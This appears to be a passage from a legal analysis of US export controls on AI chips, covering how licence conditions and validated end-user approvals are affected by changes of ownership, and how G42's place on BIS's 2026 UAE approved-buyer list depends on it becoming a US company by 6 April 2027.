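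The provision plainly covers a change in the rules, but it is less clear whether it covers a takeover. Suppose an American group buys the Malaysian operator from the earlier example. Exporters can now send the operator chips without a licence if they meet the reporting duties, so the operator could argue that the conditions on its existing chips have ended too. The wording allows this, since it doesn't specify why the licence requirement has to disappear. But BIS may have meant the provision only for goods that it had decontrolled. An owner that wants to stop filing reports should ask BIS first.

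In Saudi Arabia the argument isn't available, because exporters need a licence whether the buyer's parent is Saudi or American.

### The chips G42 received before July 2026

G42 is the most important case for section 750.7(i), because the approval Commerce announced in November 2025 came with security and reporting requirements. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 when BIS changed the rules for the UAE in July 2026. Since then, exporters have been able to send chips to G42 without a licence.

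On the most natural reading, the change also ended the licence conditions on the first batch. G42 is a foreign consignee, and the same chips could now go to it without a licence. Just Security reaches a similar conclusion about remote access, arguing that the limits on Chinese customers' use of data centres in the UAE came from export licences that no longer apply.

If a licence named a G42 subsidiary that isn't on the approved list, the conditions on that subsidiary may still be in force. G42 may also have made promises to the US government outside its licences, and section 750.7(i) wouldn't cancel those. Since November 2026, the EAR have separately controlled the supply of large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, which closes part of the gap that Just Security described in July.

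### If G42's approval lapses in April 2027

G42's place on the list expires on 6 April 2027 unless it becomes a US company or obtains a new approval. If it does neither, exporters will again need a licence to send it chips. The table shows how the rules are likely to apply to chips G42 already has in the UAE, assuming BIS doesn't change them again.

| What G42 does after the lapse | Does it need a licence? |
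|---|---|
| Keeps using the chips for the same purpose | Probably not |
| Sells them to an Emirati company that isn't on the list | Yes |
| Sells them to a company still on the list | Probably not |
| Moves them to another country | Depends on the destination and the recipient |
| Starts using them for a different purpose | Probably, but a change may be hard to establish |

The EAR regulate exports, reexports and transfers, and running chips that have already been delivered is none of these. G42 could therefore probably keep using the chips it had received lawfully. Replacements for failed chips would be exports, though, and would need a licence or an exception. The data centre wouldn't have to close in April, but its capacity could shrink as chips wore out.

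It is less certain whether the conditions on the first batch would return. Section 750.7(i) provides that the parties "are no longer bound", under a heading about terminating conditions, and has no clause that revives them. G42 could argue that the conditions ended permanently. BIS could reply that it released G42 only because no licence was necessary, and that this reason no longer applies. G42 has the stronger argument on the text. If BIS wants the conditions back, it would be safer to write them into a new rule or the next licence G42 needs.

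A change in end use is a transfer, but the original use may be hard to establish for chips that arrived after July without needing a licence. For a licensed chip, the application describes the use that BIS approved. Without an application, there may be only contracts, emails and whatever the machines were doing on 6 April, and the EAR don't specify which of these defines the original use.

Revocation wouldn't provide an obvious way to recover the chips, because section 750.8 has no procedure for recalling goods the buyer has already installed. BIS could put G42 on the Entity List, which would restrict future supplies but leave the existing servers in Abu Dhabi.

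The planned solution could itself require a licence. Just Security reports that Emirati officials have promised G42 will become a US company, mostly owned by American investors. If the investors buy shares in the existing company, the end user of the chips stays the same. If G42 moves its data centres into a new American company, that company becomes the end user. The move would then count as a transfer and need a licence, unless the new company was already on the approved list. G42 would be wise to settle the new company's status before moving any servers into it.

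### The 4,000 delivered chips

When the American group buys the Saudi company's shares, the 4,000 delivered chips can stay where they are, and the company can probably keep using them without a new licence. The manufacturer may have to hold back the other 6,000, which could leave some data halls half-finished while others run normally. The Saudi company must still meet its licence conditions. If the American group wants to use the chips for its own AI models instead of the approved cloud service, someone must first obtain a licence for the change.

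**Asset sale.** If the group's separate company buys the chips, it needs BIS's approval before it takes over their use. Making that approval a condition of closing would protect the purchaser from paying $120 million for machines it isn't allowed to run. A purchaser that closed without approval could ship them to the United States without a reexport licence, but the Saudi data centre it bought would then have no chips.

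If a Shenzhen group buys the shares, the closing is not a transfer, just as it was not for the American group. The parent-company test applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers chips to a company with a Chinese parent, and here the company already has them. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to the 6,000 undelivered chips, but the group could gain control of the 4,000 installed ones without any application to BIS. The rules would still restrict what the group did next. Training its own models on the chips would probably change the end use, and 4,000 H200s are several times the threshold in the November 2026 control on computing power for Chinese companies. But if the Saudi company kept serving Saudi banks, BIS might have no transaction to license, unless the original licence included a condition on changes of ownership.

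## Validated end-users: approvals for listed buyers

An individual licence belongs to the exporter, so a foreign company that changes hands depends on each of its suppliers to resolve any licence issues with BIS. For a validated end-user (VEU), BIS approves the buyer itself, and the approval covers all its suppliers. If a change of owner ended that approval, every supplier would need a licence from that day.

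BIS created the programme in June 2007 to make trade easier for Chinese sites with a record of purely civilian work, in a rule that also tightened controls on goods for military use in China (BIS, 2007). India became an eligible destination in early October, and later that month BIS named the first five validated end-users, all of them in China (BIS, 2007). Most of the listings have covered chipmaking equipment and technology rather than AI chips, but they are the best evidence of what BIS does when a listed buyer is restructured or sold.

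### How a company gets onto the list

Either the company or one of its suppliers can apply. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires the application to describe the company's structure, ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and its relationships with governments and armed forces. The application must also give each item's classification and intended use, and every site's address. Someone with authority to bind the company signs a statement that it will follow the rules and let US officials inspect its premises. BIS therefore knows who owns a validated end-user at the time of approval, which it doesn't always know about a buyer on an individual licence.

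The End-User Review Committee, which also maintains the Entity List, decides the application. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, it has 30 days to do so after all its members receive a complete application, excluding time spent waiting for more information. The committee must be unanimous to admit a company or add items to an existing approval, but it can remove a company or an item by majority vote. Adding a company to the Entity List takes a majority and removing one takes a unanimous vote, so in both cases the stricter outcome needs fewer votes. A department that disagrees with the committee's decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, as it can with a licence decision.

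Under these voting rules, a listed company could keep its approval after a sale to an owner that the committee would not have admitted. Suppose the Defense Department distrusts the new owner but the State, Energy and Commerce departments don't. If the new owner had to apply from scratch, Defense alone could block the approval, at least until an appeal. But if the old listing continues, Defense needs a majority to end it.

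Each entry on the list names a company, the items it may receive and the sites where it may receive them ("eligible destinations"). Samsung's entry, for example, covered one plant in Xi'an. Under section 748.15(d), the company may use the items at its own facility or at one over which it has "effective control", but it may transfer them only as BIS authorises. A purchaser that buys the machines but not the company therefore can't rely on the seller's listing or use it to equip its other plants.

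### The duty to report a new owner

Section 748.15 does not expressly mention a change of ownership. The closest rule is paragraph (a)(5), which treats the information in an application as "continuing representations of existing facts or circumstances". The Bureau of Industry and Security requires prompt reporting of "any material or substantive change" relating to the authorisation, both before and after it decides on the application. The application must describe the company's ownership, so a takeover would make that description wrong, and it is hard to see how the change could be immaterial.

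The provision sets no deadline in days and no ownership percentage. It also doesn't specify who has to report, although a supplier may have made the original application and may know nothing about the sale. Most importantly, nothing in the provision automatically ends a listing when ownership changes or requires suppliers to stop shipping while BIS considers the new owner, although BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the listing. The natural reading is that the listing continues until BIS acts, provided the company still exists and still runs the listed site.

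BIS wrote a clearer rule for two other lists in January 2025. Section 748.16 covers approved chip designers and approved companies that assemble and test chips for others. A listed company must ask BIS to modify its entry if control of the company changes, and to remove the entry if the company is dissolved. The committee reviews a modification request under the same criteria as a new application. A company with an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country can't join either list, so a Chinese purchaser would presumably fail the review.

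BIS had rewritten section 748.15 in the same month without adding a similar rule. That could mean a validated end-user only has to report its new owner, without asking for a new decision. But BIS may have thought the general reporting duty was enough. Even section 748.16 doesn't establish whether suppliers can keep using the old entry during the review.

A supplier may not notice that a validated end-user has been sold. Before its first shipment, the supplier must obtain a certificate from the validated end-user about end use and compliance, but BIS's *Revisions to Authorization Validated End-User Provisions* (2012) confirms that it doesn't need another one later. The 2012 rule also introduced notices, but the supplier sends these to the buyer, and they cover the contents of shipments. To be told about a new shareholder, a supplier would need a clause in its sales contract.

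### Renamed, merged and restructured companies

BIS has amended the list many times. In the cases most relevant to a change of control, it usually kept the approval and corrected the entry.

The most interesting case is Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip maker. SK Telecom, a mobile operator, took control in February 2012 by buying about 21 per cent of the company, which became SK hynix. In July, BIS (2012) changed the names of the two Hynix companies on the list and of their sites, and kept both approvals. It attributed the changes to the companies' "normal course of business" and not to any activities of concern. This comes close to a published precedent for keeping a listing after the listed company's parent is taken over, but it is a weak one because BIS presented its decision as a change of names and control had passed between South Korean shareholders.

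BIS's *Addition and Revision to the List of Validated End-Users* (2013) changed the entry for Lam Research Corporation, an American maker of chip tools, to one for Lam Research Service Co., Ltd., its Chinese subsidiary. BIS again called this a change of name, but the two are separate legal entities, so BIS was evidently willing to move an approval from one company to another within a group by editing the entry.

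When BIS amended the entry for SK hynix Semiconductor (China) in October 2023, it overlooked that SK hynix Semiconductor (Wuxi) had merged into that company. Three weeks later, BIS's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) corrected the mistake by deleting the Wuxi company's entry as duplicative. The China company kept its own listing, but it had been on the list since 2010, so the case doesn't show whether a surviving company without its own listing could have taken over the Wuxi company's.

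The fourth case may be the only one in which a listed site went to a Chinese buyer. BIS's rule *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorization in the People's Republic of China* (June 2016) kept the chip designer AMD's listing but removed one of its facilities from it. Less than two months earlier, AMD had sold 85 per cent of its assembly and test plant in Suzhou to Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics, a Chinese company. The timing suggests that Suzhou was the facility removed, as does AMD's current entry, which has sites only in Shanghai and Beijing.

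### Intel's plant in Dalian

The clearest example of a sale is Intel's plant in Dalian, in north-east China. It makes NAND flash, the type of memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. In October 2020, Intel agreed to sell its NAND business to SK hynix for $9 billion, in two stages more than three years apart.

| Date | The sale | The VEU listing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Intel owns the plant | BIS lists Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) Ltd. with two sites |
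| November 2016 | Intel owns the plant | BIS amends the entry for the last time |
| December 2021 | SK hynix pays $7 billion and takes over the plant and the solid-state drive business, while Intel keeps making memory wafers there | Still in Intel's name |
| March 2025 | SK hynix pays the rest, about $2 billion, and takes over the remaining technology and staff | Still in Intel's name |
| August 2025 | SK hynix owns the whole business | BIS announces the removal of "Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) Ltd" |
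| 31 December 2025 | SK hynix owns the whole business | The listing ends |

The list BIS published in February 2025 shows that the agency had not changed the entry since 2016. During the first stage, this was easy to reconcile with the rules because Intel still ran production at the plant after SK hynix bought it, and section 748.15(d) lets a validated end-user receive goods at a facility it controls but does not own.

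After March 2025, that explanation no longer applied. For about nine months, the list named an Intel company for a plant that SK hynix wholly owned. Whether suppliers could still rely on the entry depended partly on the form of the deal. If SK hynix had bought the shares of Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) Ltd., the listed company still existed and ran the listed site, and a supplier had a good argument that the approval continued. If SK hynix had instead moved the plant into a company of its own, the entry named a different company. BIS's notices don't resolve this.

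The case therefore proves only that a sale does not automatically remove a company from the list, and that BIS may leave an entry unchanged for years after a publicly announced deal. It doesn't prove that every shipment after March 2025 was lawful, or that BIS had approved the new owner. BIS may have received a report of the sale and seen no reason to act, or it may have sent the companies private instructions.

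Two other facts call for caution in applying the case to AI chips. The purchaser came from an allied country and its plant in Wuxi was already on the list, so BIS had vetted the group. The Dalian entry also allowed less than the Samsung and Wuxi entries. In October 2023, BIS's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) expanded the Samsung and Wuxi approvals to nearly everything subject to the EAR that their memory plants needed, except extreme ultraviolet equipment, the machines that print the finest circuits. It also released those two companies from several restrictions on supplying advanced chip plants in China. The Dalian entry received neither benefit, so BIS had less at stake in leaving it unchanged than it would in leaving unchanged an entry that let a data centre buy 100,000 AI chips.

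### The removals of August 2025

On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it would remove the Dalian plant, Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK hynix's plant in Wuxi from the list. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) gives no reason except that the committee had decided to remove them. BIS explained the decision in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), where it called the programme a "Biden-era loophole" and objected that foreign-owned chip plants in China had a privilege that no American-owned plant had.

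The label "Biden-era" fits the 2023 expansion but not the programme, which was sixteen years older, or the Dalian entry, which dated from 2013. The complaint about foreign ownership is more revealing. It would have been false if Intel had still owned the Dalian plant, so BIS must have known about the sale even though its rule still used Intel's name. (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities* (2025) describes the plant as SK hynix's.)

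BIS didn't give the sale as a reason for removing Dalian's approval, and it removed Samsung and the SK hynix plant in Wuxi at the same time, although neither had changed hands. But if Intel had kept the Dalian plant, BIS could not have justified the removal as taking a privilege away from foreign owners. The new owner's nationality may well have mattered as part of a change of policy, rather than through a review of the purchaser.

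A fourth plant was affected, although it had never appeared on the public list. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced that its Nanjing site would lose its VEU status on the same date. Section 748.15 recognises only the companies named in supplement no. 7 to part 748, so it isn't obvious how an unpublished approval fitted the rules. A purchaser therefore can't be certain that a company missing from the list has no approval.

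BIS delayed the removals until 31 December 2025, 120 days after publication, to give suppliers time to obtain licences. It promised licences for running the existing plants but not for expanding their capacity or upgrading their technology. It expected 1,000 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 495 hours. That is just under half an hour per application, which can only be the time it takes to complete the form. ArentFox Schiff doubted whether BIS, given its existing delays, could issue the licences in time to prevent disruption.

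The US government reportedly solved that problem at the last moment by granting annual licences that let Samsung and SK hynix bring chipmaking tools to their Chinese plants during 2026. TSMC also announced an annual licence for its Nanjing plant. An annual licence lets BIS reconsider a plant's owner every year, whereas a VEU listing has no expiry date.

The policy against upgrades has not stopped investment. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that both companies are increasing equipment spending through 2027 at their Chinese NAND plants (SK hynix's is in Dalian) and upgrading production lines. Either BIS has licensed more than it said it would, or the companies are relying on tools that don't need its approval. Wang also reports that their access to Western tools is becoming less predictable.

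### Data centres and the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS extended the programme to AI chips in October 2024. It divided VEU approvals into a "general" type, for the existing companies in China and India, and a new type for data centres elsewhere. An applicant for data-centre status has to describe its security, its network and its need for the chips. It must also disclose any corporate relationship with companies on the Entity List, or with government or military organisations in Macau and the D:5 countries. The answers would reveal many troublesome shareholders, at least when the company applies.

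In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule made ownership much more important. It sorted companies largely by the location of their headquarters and their ultimate parent's, and it divided data-centre approvals into universal and national ones. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) sets out the scheme, which in simplified form looked like this:

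| Headquarters of the company and its ultimate parent | Data-centre approval | Other treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One of 19 favoured places, including the United States, Japan and Taiwan | Universal: one approval for data centres in most of the world | Licence exception for deliveries within the 19 |
| Most other countries | National: a separate approval for each country | Exception for small orders, and presumed approval of licences until the country's allocation ran out |
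| Macau or a D:5 country | None | Presumption of denial |

A takeover could move a company from one row to another. If an American group bought the Saudi data-centre company, the company could seek universal status through its new parent. If a Saudi group bought a Dutch operator, the operator would lose the licence exception, which was unavailable if either the company or its parent had its headquarters outside the 19 places. The operator would still qualify for universal status under a literal reading of section 748.15(b), which requires the company to be headquartered in one of those places "or" to have an ultimate parent there.

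Under the same literal reading, a Dutch operator could keep its universal status after a Chinese group acquired it, which BIS almost certainly did not intend. That result depends on a single "or" in the ownership test, though BIS could have revoked the status in such a case.

The limits on computing power would also have complicated takeovers. A universal company could place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. The total included the computing power of its parents and subsidiaries. Suppose a Japanese group with 90,000 chips in Japan bought the Saudi company with its full order of 10,000 identical chips. The Saudi site would hold 10 per cent of the combined total, over the limit for a single country. The rule barred companies from installing or transferring computing power beyond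 these limits, but it is unclear whether buying a company with chips already in place counted as either. At the least, the group probably could not have added more chips in Saudi Arabia.

National companies had a fixed allocation for each country instead. By the last quarter of 2026, that allocation was to reach about 4.3 billion units of total processing performance, equivalent to more than 200,000 H200s. Each approved company had its own allocation, so two that merged would presumably have had to share a single one. If each had already used 60 per cent of its allocation, the merged company would have been 20 per cent over the limit.

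If different companies owned and operated the chips, the rules also required the operator to have its own approval of the same type. If a data-centre company sold its chips to a bank and leased them back, the bank would therefore have needed VEU status, even though such a sale doesn't normally count as a transfer.

### What is left of the programme

General VEU approvals remain in use. In May 2026 the list had five companies, all subsidiaries of American groups: AMD, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Boeing's composites plant in China, and GE in India. BIS had removed others in December 2024 through *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), a rule that also added 140 companies to the Entity List.

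In May 2025, BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. That left it unclear whether companies could still use the data-centre approval scheme, because an approval scheme isn't a prohibition. The scheme's text stayed in the EAR, and some of its security obligations for data centres took effect on 15 January 2026, when no data centre was on the list.

BIS had published no data-centre approval by 17 May 2026. Since creating the data-centre category, it had amended the list only twice, in December 2024 and December 2025, and both times it removed companies. An unpublished approval is possible, as the case of TSMC's Nanjing plant shows, and the January 2025 text lets a company use its authorisation letter before its data centre's address appears in the list. But no company is publicly known to have received chips this way.

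When the worldwide licence requirement ended in November 2026, universal status lost most of its remaining purpose, whether or not a company could still obtain it. A listing could still be useful in Saudi Arabia, but BIS created a separate list for the Emirates instead of using the data-centre VEU.

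## G42 and the 2026 list of approved buyers in the UAE

BIS put the Emirati list into force on 10 July 2026, in a rule that also moved the whole country into a more favourable country group. The UAE left Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which limit licence exceptions because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and joined NATO members and other US allies in A:5. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the UAE is the only country in A:5 outside the multilateral regimes through which supplier countries coordinate their export controls.

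The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. It links the chip approvals to a May 2025 AI agreement, in which the UAE promised to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

AI chips need a licence unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are on the list. Suppose Core42 orders 1,000 servers and plans to lease 100 to an unlisted Emirati hospital group. The exporter would need a licence for at least those 100, and for the whole order if it shipped all 1,000 as one transaction. A hospital that only bought computing time from Core42 probably wouldn't count as an end user, because it would never receive a server.

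The condition doesn't cover the purchaser or any intermediate consignee, so a bank that isn't on the list could buy the servers and lease them to Core42, as long as Core42 received and used them.

The law firm Covington noted that in July BIS wrote the exemption into the paragraph on the weaker tier of chips but left the paragraph on the strongest chips unchanged. Exporters of the strongest chips had to rely on the rule's preamble and on the list itself, which refers to both paragraphs. BIS kept the exemption when it replaced the worldwide licence requirement in November.

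### Who is on the list

Supplement no. 8 to part 740 divides the approved recipients into three groups, with different benefits:

| Recipients | Chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Subsidiaries | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Yes | Yes | State-owned corporations excluded | None |
| Group 42 Holding Ltd (G42), "including G42 Cloud Technology LLC", and Core42 Technology Projects LLC | Yes | No | No general extension | 6 April 2027 |
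| Amazon.com, Apple, Google LLC, Meta Platforms, Microsoft, OpenAI Group PBC, Oracle and X.AI LLC | Yes | Yes | All | None |

BIS doesn't name the government agencies, so exporters have to decide for themselves whether a public body is one. State-owned corporations, contractors and grantees don't count. If an Emirati ministry turned its computing department into a state-owned company, the new company would need its own approval, even though the government still owned the machines and the same people ran them.

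The word "including" in G42's entry could mean that G42 Cloud Technology is one example of the subsidiaries covered, or the only one. The narrower reading is better, because BIS expressly extended the American companies' approvals to their subsidiaries but didn't do so for G42. It also gave Core42 a separate entry, although Core42 is a G42 subsidiary, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. An exporter with an order from any other G42 company should assume it needs a licence.

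Strategic Trade Authorization lets the American companies bring in equipment such as thermal imaging cameras to guard a data centre. It can also exempt an investor from some mandatory filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of sensitive American businesses. G42 and Core42 get neither benefit from the list.

Unlike a VEU entry, which ties chips to a site, the list doesn't restrict where in the UAE they can go. BIS left the address column for G42 and Core42 blank and marked it "reserved". A note lets companies in that table receive goods under Strategic Trade Authorization at any of their UAE addresses, but neither G42 nor Core42 qualifies for that authorization.

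Any other company in the UAE, including an American one, can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the company and, if the request is approved, to start adding it. The Defense Department, which can block a new validated end-user at least until an appeal, has no formal role in this decision. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't specified what a request must contain, and suggests including the company's structure and evidence of its compliance programme.

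The supplement doesn't require a listed company to report a new owner, and it doesn't end the company's approval when ownership changes. But the approval doesn't override the EAR's other controls on end uses and end users. Covington expects the parent-company test to keep applying too, so if a Chinese group bought G42, exporters would need a licence from the day of the sale, even if G42 were still on the list.

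### The deadline of 6 April 2027

BIS states the condition for G42 and Core42 differently in the preamble and the supplement. In the preamble, it explains that both will have to apply for approval to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. A note in the supplement provides that their authorisation "shall automatically expire" on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS", and doesn't mention becoming a US company.

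If G42 changes its ownership in time and BIS does nothing, G42 wouldn't have to apply again under the preamble, but its approval would still expire under the note. Because the note is part of the regulation and the preamble only explains it, an exporter would be unwise to ship after 6 April without seeing a notice from BIS.

Because the terms are ambiguous, the law firms summarize them differently. Covington writes that the approvals expire unless the two companies become US companies first, while Steptoe mentions only the automatic expiry and the possibility of a notice. Latham & Watkins combines the two accounts and adds further approval as another way to keep the status. Latham's version is the safest summary, as long as the parties remember that BIS still has to act.

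BIS hasn't defined "notice". It could presumably write to G42, but suppliers would want the change published in the Federal Register, because otherwise the published list would still show an expired approval.

The approval ends on 6 April, 270 days after the rule took effect on 10 July. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, gives 10 April instead. That is 270 days after 14 July, when the rule appeared in the Federal Register, which may explain the mistake. An exporter that relied on the later date could ship controlled chips for several days after the approval had ended.

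### What counts as a US company

The Federal Register text doesn't define "U.S. companies", as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) confirms. The phrase could mean companies that are incorporated in the U.S., have their headquarters there or are majority-owned by U.S. owners. G42 could meet any one of these tests without meeting the others.

| Test | How G42 could meet it | What could stay the same |
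|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Put a new Delaware company at the top of the group, or move its own registration there | Shareholders, managers and head office |
| Headquarters | Move its senior managers to the United States | Shareholders and place of registration |
| Majority ownership | Sell more than half of its shares to Americans | Managers, head office and place of registration |

The EAR give some support to treating incorporation as the test, since for certain other purposes they define a "U.S. person" to include a company organised under American law. But incorporation would be a very weak condition, because G42 could form a Delaware company in a few days and the same people in Abu Dhabi would still control the chips. BIS is very unlikely to have allowed nine months for a step that quick.

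The wording of the July rule best fits a test based on where a company is headquartered. BIS calls G42 and Core42 "UAE-based" in the same sentence that requires them to become American, and it describes the eight American companies as "U.S.-headquartered". Morrison Foerster also paraphrases the condition in terms of headquarters. The parent-company test and the November exemption for American buyers in countries such as Malaysia depend on headquarters too, though under both, the location of the ultimate parent can be enough. If BIS took the same approach here, G42 could stay in Abu Dhabi as a subsidiary of an American company. However, BIS didn't use the term "U.S.-headquartered" in the condition itself, which is some evidence against this reading.

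Emirati officials have reportedly promised that Americans will own most of G42, so they seem to think majority ownership would make it an American company. That can't be the test BIS generally uses. Apple and Microsoft have shareholders all over the world, and BIS called both companies US-headquartered without asking how many of those shareholders were American. BIS could still accept majority American ownership as sufficient for G42.

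Even then, the parties would have to agree on how to count American ownership. Suppose three American investors buy 20, 16 and 15 per cent of G42, and a single Emirati shareholder keeps the other 49. Americans would own 51 per cent, but none of them would be G42's parent, and the Emirati shareholder could win any vote in which the three disagreed. G42 would still have its headquarters in Abu Dhabi. An American private equity fund would also be hard to classify if much of its money came from Emirati investors, because the fund's managers and the people who profit from it could have different nationalities.

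Having a business in the United States, as Core42 already does, doesn't meet any of the three tests. Core42 has taken 20 megawatts of capacity in a converted office building in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026).

The condition also covers both G42 and Core42. If Americans buy a majority of G42, they indirectly acquire its stake in Core42, which should be enough to satisfy an ownership test. Under an incorporation test, Core42 might need its own US registration. It would be sensible for G42 to ask BIS to confirm each company's position by name.

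### American investors and the talks of 2026

The American plan for chips in the UAE favoured American owners from the start. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) describes a proposal to let the country import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth reserved for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. The first approvals, in October 2025, went to American companies such as Oracle while G42's applications were still pending, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 received approval the following month.

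G42 already had American shareholders by then. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a board seat, after G42 removed Huawei equipment from its operations. G42's other investors include Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs the company. BIS knew about Microsoft's investment when it set its deadline, so selling another minority stake is unlikely to be enough.

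Reports of a sale became more specific over the summer. In mid-July, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) in the Dubai daily Al Bayan. On 3 September, Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of exploratory talks with possible investors to raise billions of dollars.

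According to TNW's account of Bloomberg's reporting the next day, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. They had made no final decision. A G42 representative told Bloomberg that the company doesn't comment on confidential discussions or potential transactions.

No sale, new American company or extension seems to have been announced by early December. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), a copy of the codified text last checked in late August, has the same entries and expiry date as the July rule. G42 has four months left, which is very little time to sell control of a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, especially if buyers first want to know what BIS will accept.

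### What each outcome would mean for G42

A sale of G42 could affect two permissions: its place on the July list and the November 2025 approval for up to 35,000 GB300 chips or their equivalent. That approval presumably rests on ordinary licences held by G42's suppliers.

The July rule didn't cancel existing licences. Chips that a supplier has since shipped to G42 without using its licence shouldn't count against the quantity the licence allows. How much of that quantity remains is unknown. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* records that a first batch of Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, but it doesn't give their number or identify a licence. If the licences run for the usual four years, suppliers could ship the rest until about November 2029.

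| What happens | Place on the July list | Unused part of the November 2025 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Americans buy a majority before 6 April | Continues if BIS accepts G42 as a US company and gives notice | The supplier should apply again |
| A new US company takes over the data centres without being named | Doesn't cover the new company | Doesn't cover the new company |
| Americans buy a majority after 6 April | Has expired, and the sale doesn't revive it | Usable until the sale, after which the supplier should apply again |
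| No sale | Expires unless BIS extends or renews it | Usable if still valid |

If American investors bought 51 per cent of Group 42 Holding Ltd in February 2027, the listed company would still exist, and suppliers could keep shipping to it until the 6 April deadline. What happened after that would depend on whether BIS treated G42 as a US company because of its new shareholders, and on whether it issued a notice.

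The sale would put the licence at risk in the meantime, because the better reading of section 750.7 is that a supplier should wait for a new approval after its customer changes owners. If BIS decided that a company run from Abu Dhabi wasn't American enough, the listing would expire in April and suppliers could no longer safely use the old licence, which would leave G42 worse off than if it had done nothing. The investors could avoid this by making a written decision from BIS a condition of closing.

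The result would be different if the buyer were one of the eight American companies on the list. If Microsoft alone raised its stake above 50 per cent, G42 would presumably become a Microsoft subsidiary and share Microsoft's approval, which has no expiry date and includes Strategic Trade Authorization. The meaning of "U.S. company" would no longer matter, and continued chip supplies would depend less on BIS than under any other option. The note ending G42's authorisation in "this supplement" arguably does not cover the whole supplement, because it is attached to the paragraph on G42 and Core42, and Microsoft's subsidiaries get their approval from another paragraph.

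A new US company could become G42's parent or take over G42's data centres. If it becomes the parent, Group 42 Holding Ltd keeps its name and its entry on the list. The change might satisfy an incorporation test, or a headquarters test if the new parent actually ran the group from the United States. However, even this reorganisation could count as a change of ownership that requires a new licence application.

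If the new company took over the data centres itself, it wouldn't be on the list. Being American could help by itself in Malaysia or Brazil, but in the UAE even an American company has to be named or be a subsidiary of one that is. The new company would need a licence for every delivery, starting on the day it took over rather than in April. It would have the same problem if G42 merged into it, because the entry would then name a company that no longer existed. Transferring any chips G42 already had would also need approval.

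The new company could ask BIS to add it to the list. BIS has 30 days to decide and five more to give notice of its decision, so a request would have to reach it by 2 March 2027 to get an answer by 6 April, even if everyone kept to the timetable. At that point BIS promises only to start the process of changing the list, so a request in January would be much safer.

If the sale closes in June 2027 and BIS hasn't issued a notice, G42's approval will have expired two months earlier. No provision restores it if the company later becomes American. G42 would have to apply like any other company, though American owners would probably strengthen the application. A sale to one of the eight listed companies would again be an exception, because their approvals cover subsidiaries regardless of when they were acquired.

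Between April and June, suppliers could ship chips under the unused part of the November 2025 licence, if it was still valid and its conditions allowed this. They would want to deliver as many as possible before the closing. If 15,000 of the 35,000 chips were left, for example, two months might be enough to deliver them all, but the licence's conditions would apply to those shipments.

If there is no sale, G42 would have to request a new approval or persuade BIS to extend the old one by notice. BIS could plausibly extend it at the last moment, as it did in November with the suspension of the affiliates rule. BIS would judge a request on US national security and foreign policy interests, including G42's ability to comply and its record.

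In February 2026, State Department official Jacob Helberg told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check who was using its computing clusters. Its history is less reassuring. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) notes that G42's investment arm once held about $100 million of ByteDance shares. It also cites a Financial Times report about a 2022 US intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei. G42 calls that claim "false and defamatory".

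Without a new approval, suppliers would still have the old licence, and there would be no doubt about ownership because there would have been no sale. But the 35,000 chips under that licence would be about a third of the 100,000 a year that the 2025 proposal had reserved for G42. The American companies at the Abu Dhabi campus could continue to receive chips for their own use, because their approvals don't expire with G42's. G42 might then provide the land, buildings and power for its tenants' chips, as long as it didn't become an end user.

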